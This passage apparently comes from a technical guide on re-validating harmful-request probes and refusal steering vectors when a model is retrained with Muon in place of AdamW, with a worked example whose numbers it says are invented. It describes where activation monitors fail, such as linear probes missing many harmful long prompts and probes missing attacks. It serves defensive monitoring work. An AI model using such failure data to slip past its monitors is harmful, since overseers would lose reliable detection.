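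The amount of data can reverse a result. For fine-tuning, Li and colleagues found that AdamW overtook Muon as tokens per parameter increased, and that this happened at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. Pilots should therefore use about as many tokens per parameter as the full run. Even then, the better optimizer in a small pilot could be the worse one in the full model, so pilots of at least two sizes are worth training to see whether the gap between optimizers changes.

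Trends in loss don't always extrapolate either. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's speedup over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse at 7 billion. Yet in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a modified version of Muon beat AdamW by 0.04 in loss at 8 billion parameters, with hand-picked settings for both.

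Other evidence is more encouraging for small pilot runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs and found that probes for linguistic properties gave similar results across seeds, and that trends in small models predicted those in larger ones. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data had similar effects on the target model and on models up to 175 times smaller, but that models 370 times smaller predicted those effects poorly. Neither study changed the optimizer. Small pilots may also exaggerate the variation between seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models trained with different seeds became more alike in their predictions late in training, while smaller models never did.

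For these reasons, the developer has to repeat the main checks on the full model by refitting the probe, setting the threshold, testing on shifted data, and measuring the steering vector's intended effect and side effects. These checks can show whether the tools are good enough to use, but not what the optimizer changed, because there will usually be only one full model.

### A worked example with invented numbers

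All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a 30-billion-parameter model trained with AdamW and plans to train the next one with Muon. The developer's monitor for harmful requests must catch at least 60% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%, in both short and long prompts. The developer tunes both optimizers equally and trains five pairs of 1-billion-parameter pilot models, plus five shorter Muon runs that match AdamW's loss. The table shows the recall of refitted linear probes on short prompts, in percent.

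| Seed | AdamW | Muon, equal compute | Muon, equal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 66 | 63 |
| 2 | 58 | 61 | 56 |
| 3 | 65 | 66 | 67 |
| 4 | 60 | 65 | 60 |
| 5 | 63 | 65 | 62 |
| Average | 61.6 | 64.6 | 61.6 |

At equal compute, Muon's probes score 3.0 points higher on average. The differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which gives a margin of error of 2.0 points, so the lead is larger than seed variation would explain. Without pairing, the margin would be 3.5 points, and seed variation could explain the lead. At equal loss, the average difference is zero, which suggests that Muon's probes are better because its models have learned more. The developer goes ahead with Muon and tests three classifiers on the full model.

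| Classifier | Recall, short prompts | Recall, long prompts | False positives, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted linear probe | 71% | 38% | 1.1% |
| Nonlinear probe | 74% | 67% | 1.2% |
| Text only | 35% | 12% | 1.0% |

On short prompts, the linear probe has an AUROC of 0.98 and the text classifier 0.92. The probe catches twice as many harmful requests as the classifier, even though their AUROCs are close. The pilots could only process short prompts, so the probe's failure on long ones is a surprise.

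The old refusal vector had a length of 8, and the old activations had a length of 40. The new activations have a length of 100, so the developer computes a new vector and starts with a length of 20 to keep the same ratio. Refusals of harmful requests rise from 80% to 96%, but benchmark accuracy falls by 4 points, which exceeds the budget of 3. At a length of 14, refusals reach 92% and accuracy falls by 0.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.1 points. A random vector of length 14 changes the refusal rate by less than a point.

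### Keep, refit or replace

The developer should set the required recall and false-positive rate before seeing any results, then take the first of these options that meets them on every test set:

- *Keep the old probe* if the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one and, with a new threshold, the probe's recall is within about 3 points of a refitted probe's. After a new pretraining run this option is out, because only the labelled data and the fitting procedure carry over, not the direction itself.
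- *Refit a linear probe* if it clearly beats the text-only classifier and its shuffled-label control stays near chance.
- *Replace it with a nonlinear probe* if linear probes fail at every layer and a nonlinear one passes the same controls. Hewitt and Liang found that nonlinear probes tend to be less selective than linear ones at similar accuracy, so the controls matter even more here.

If none of these works, the developer should monitor the text with a separate classifier instead of relying on activations.

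Changing how a probe combines scores from different tokens is worth trying before settling on a nonlinear probe. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a standard nonlinear attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts. A version that took the highest average over short stretches of text missed 3%. A linear probe that took the peak of a moving average missed 2%, but flagged 14% of long harmless prompts.

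If the refitted steering vector cannot produce the required effect at any strength without exceeding the limit on side effects, the developer should not use steering on that model. In the invented example, the developer replaces the linear probe with the nonlinear one and uses the new refusal vector at a length of 14.
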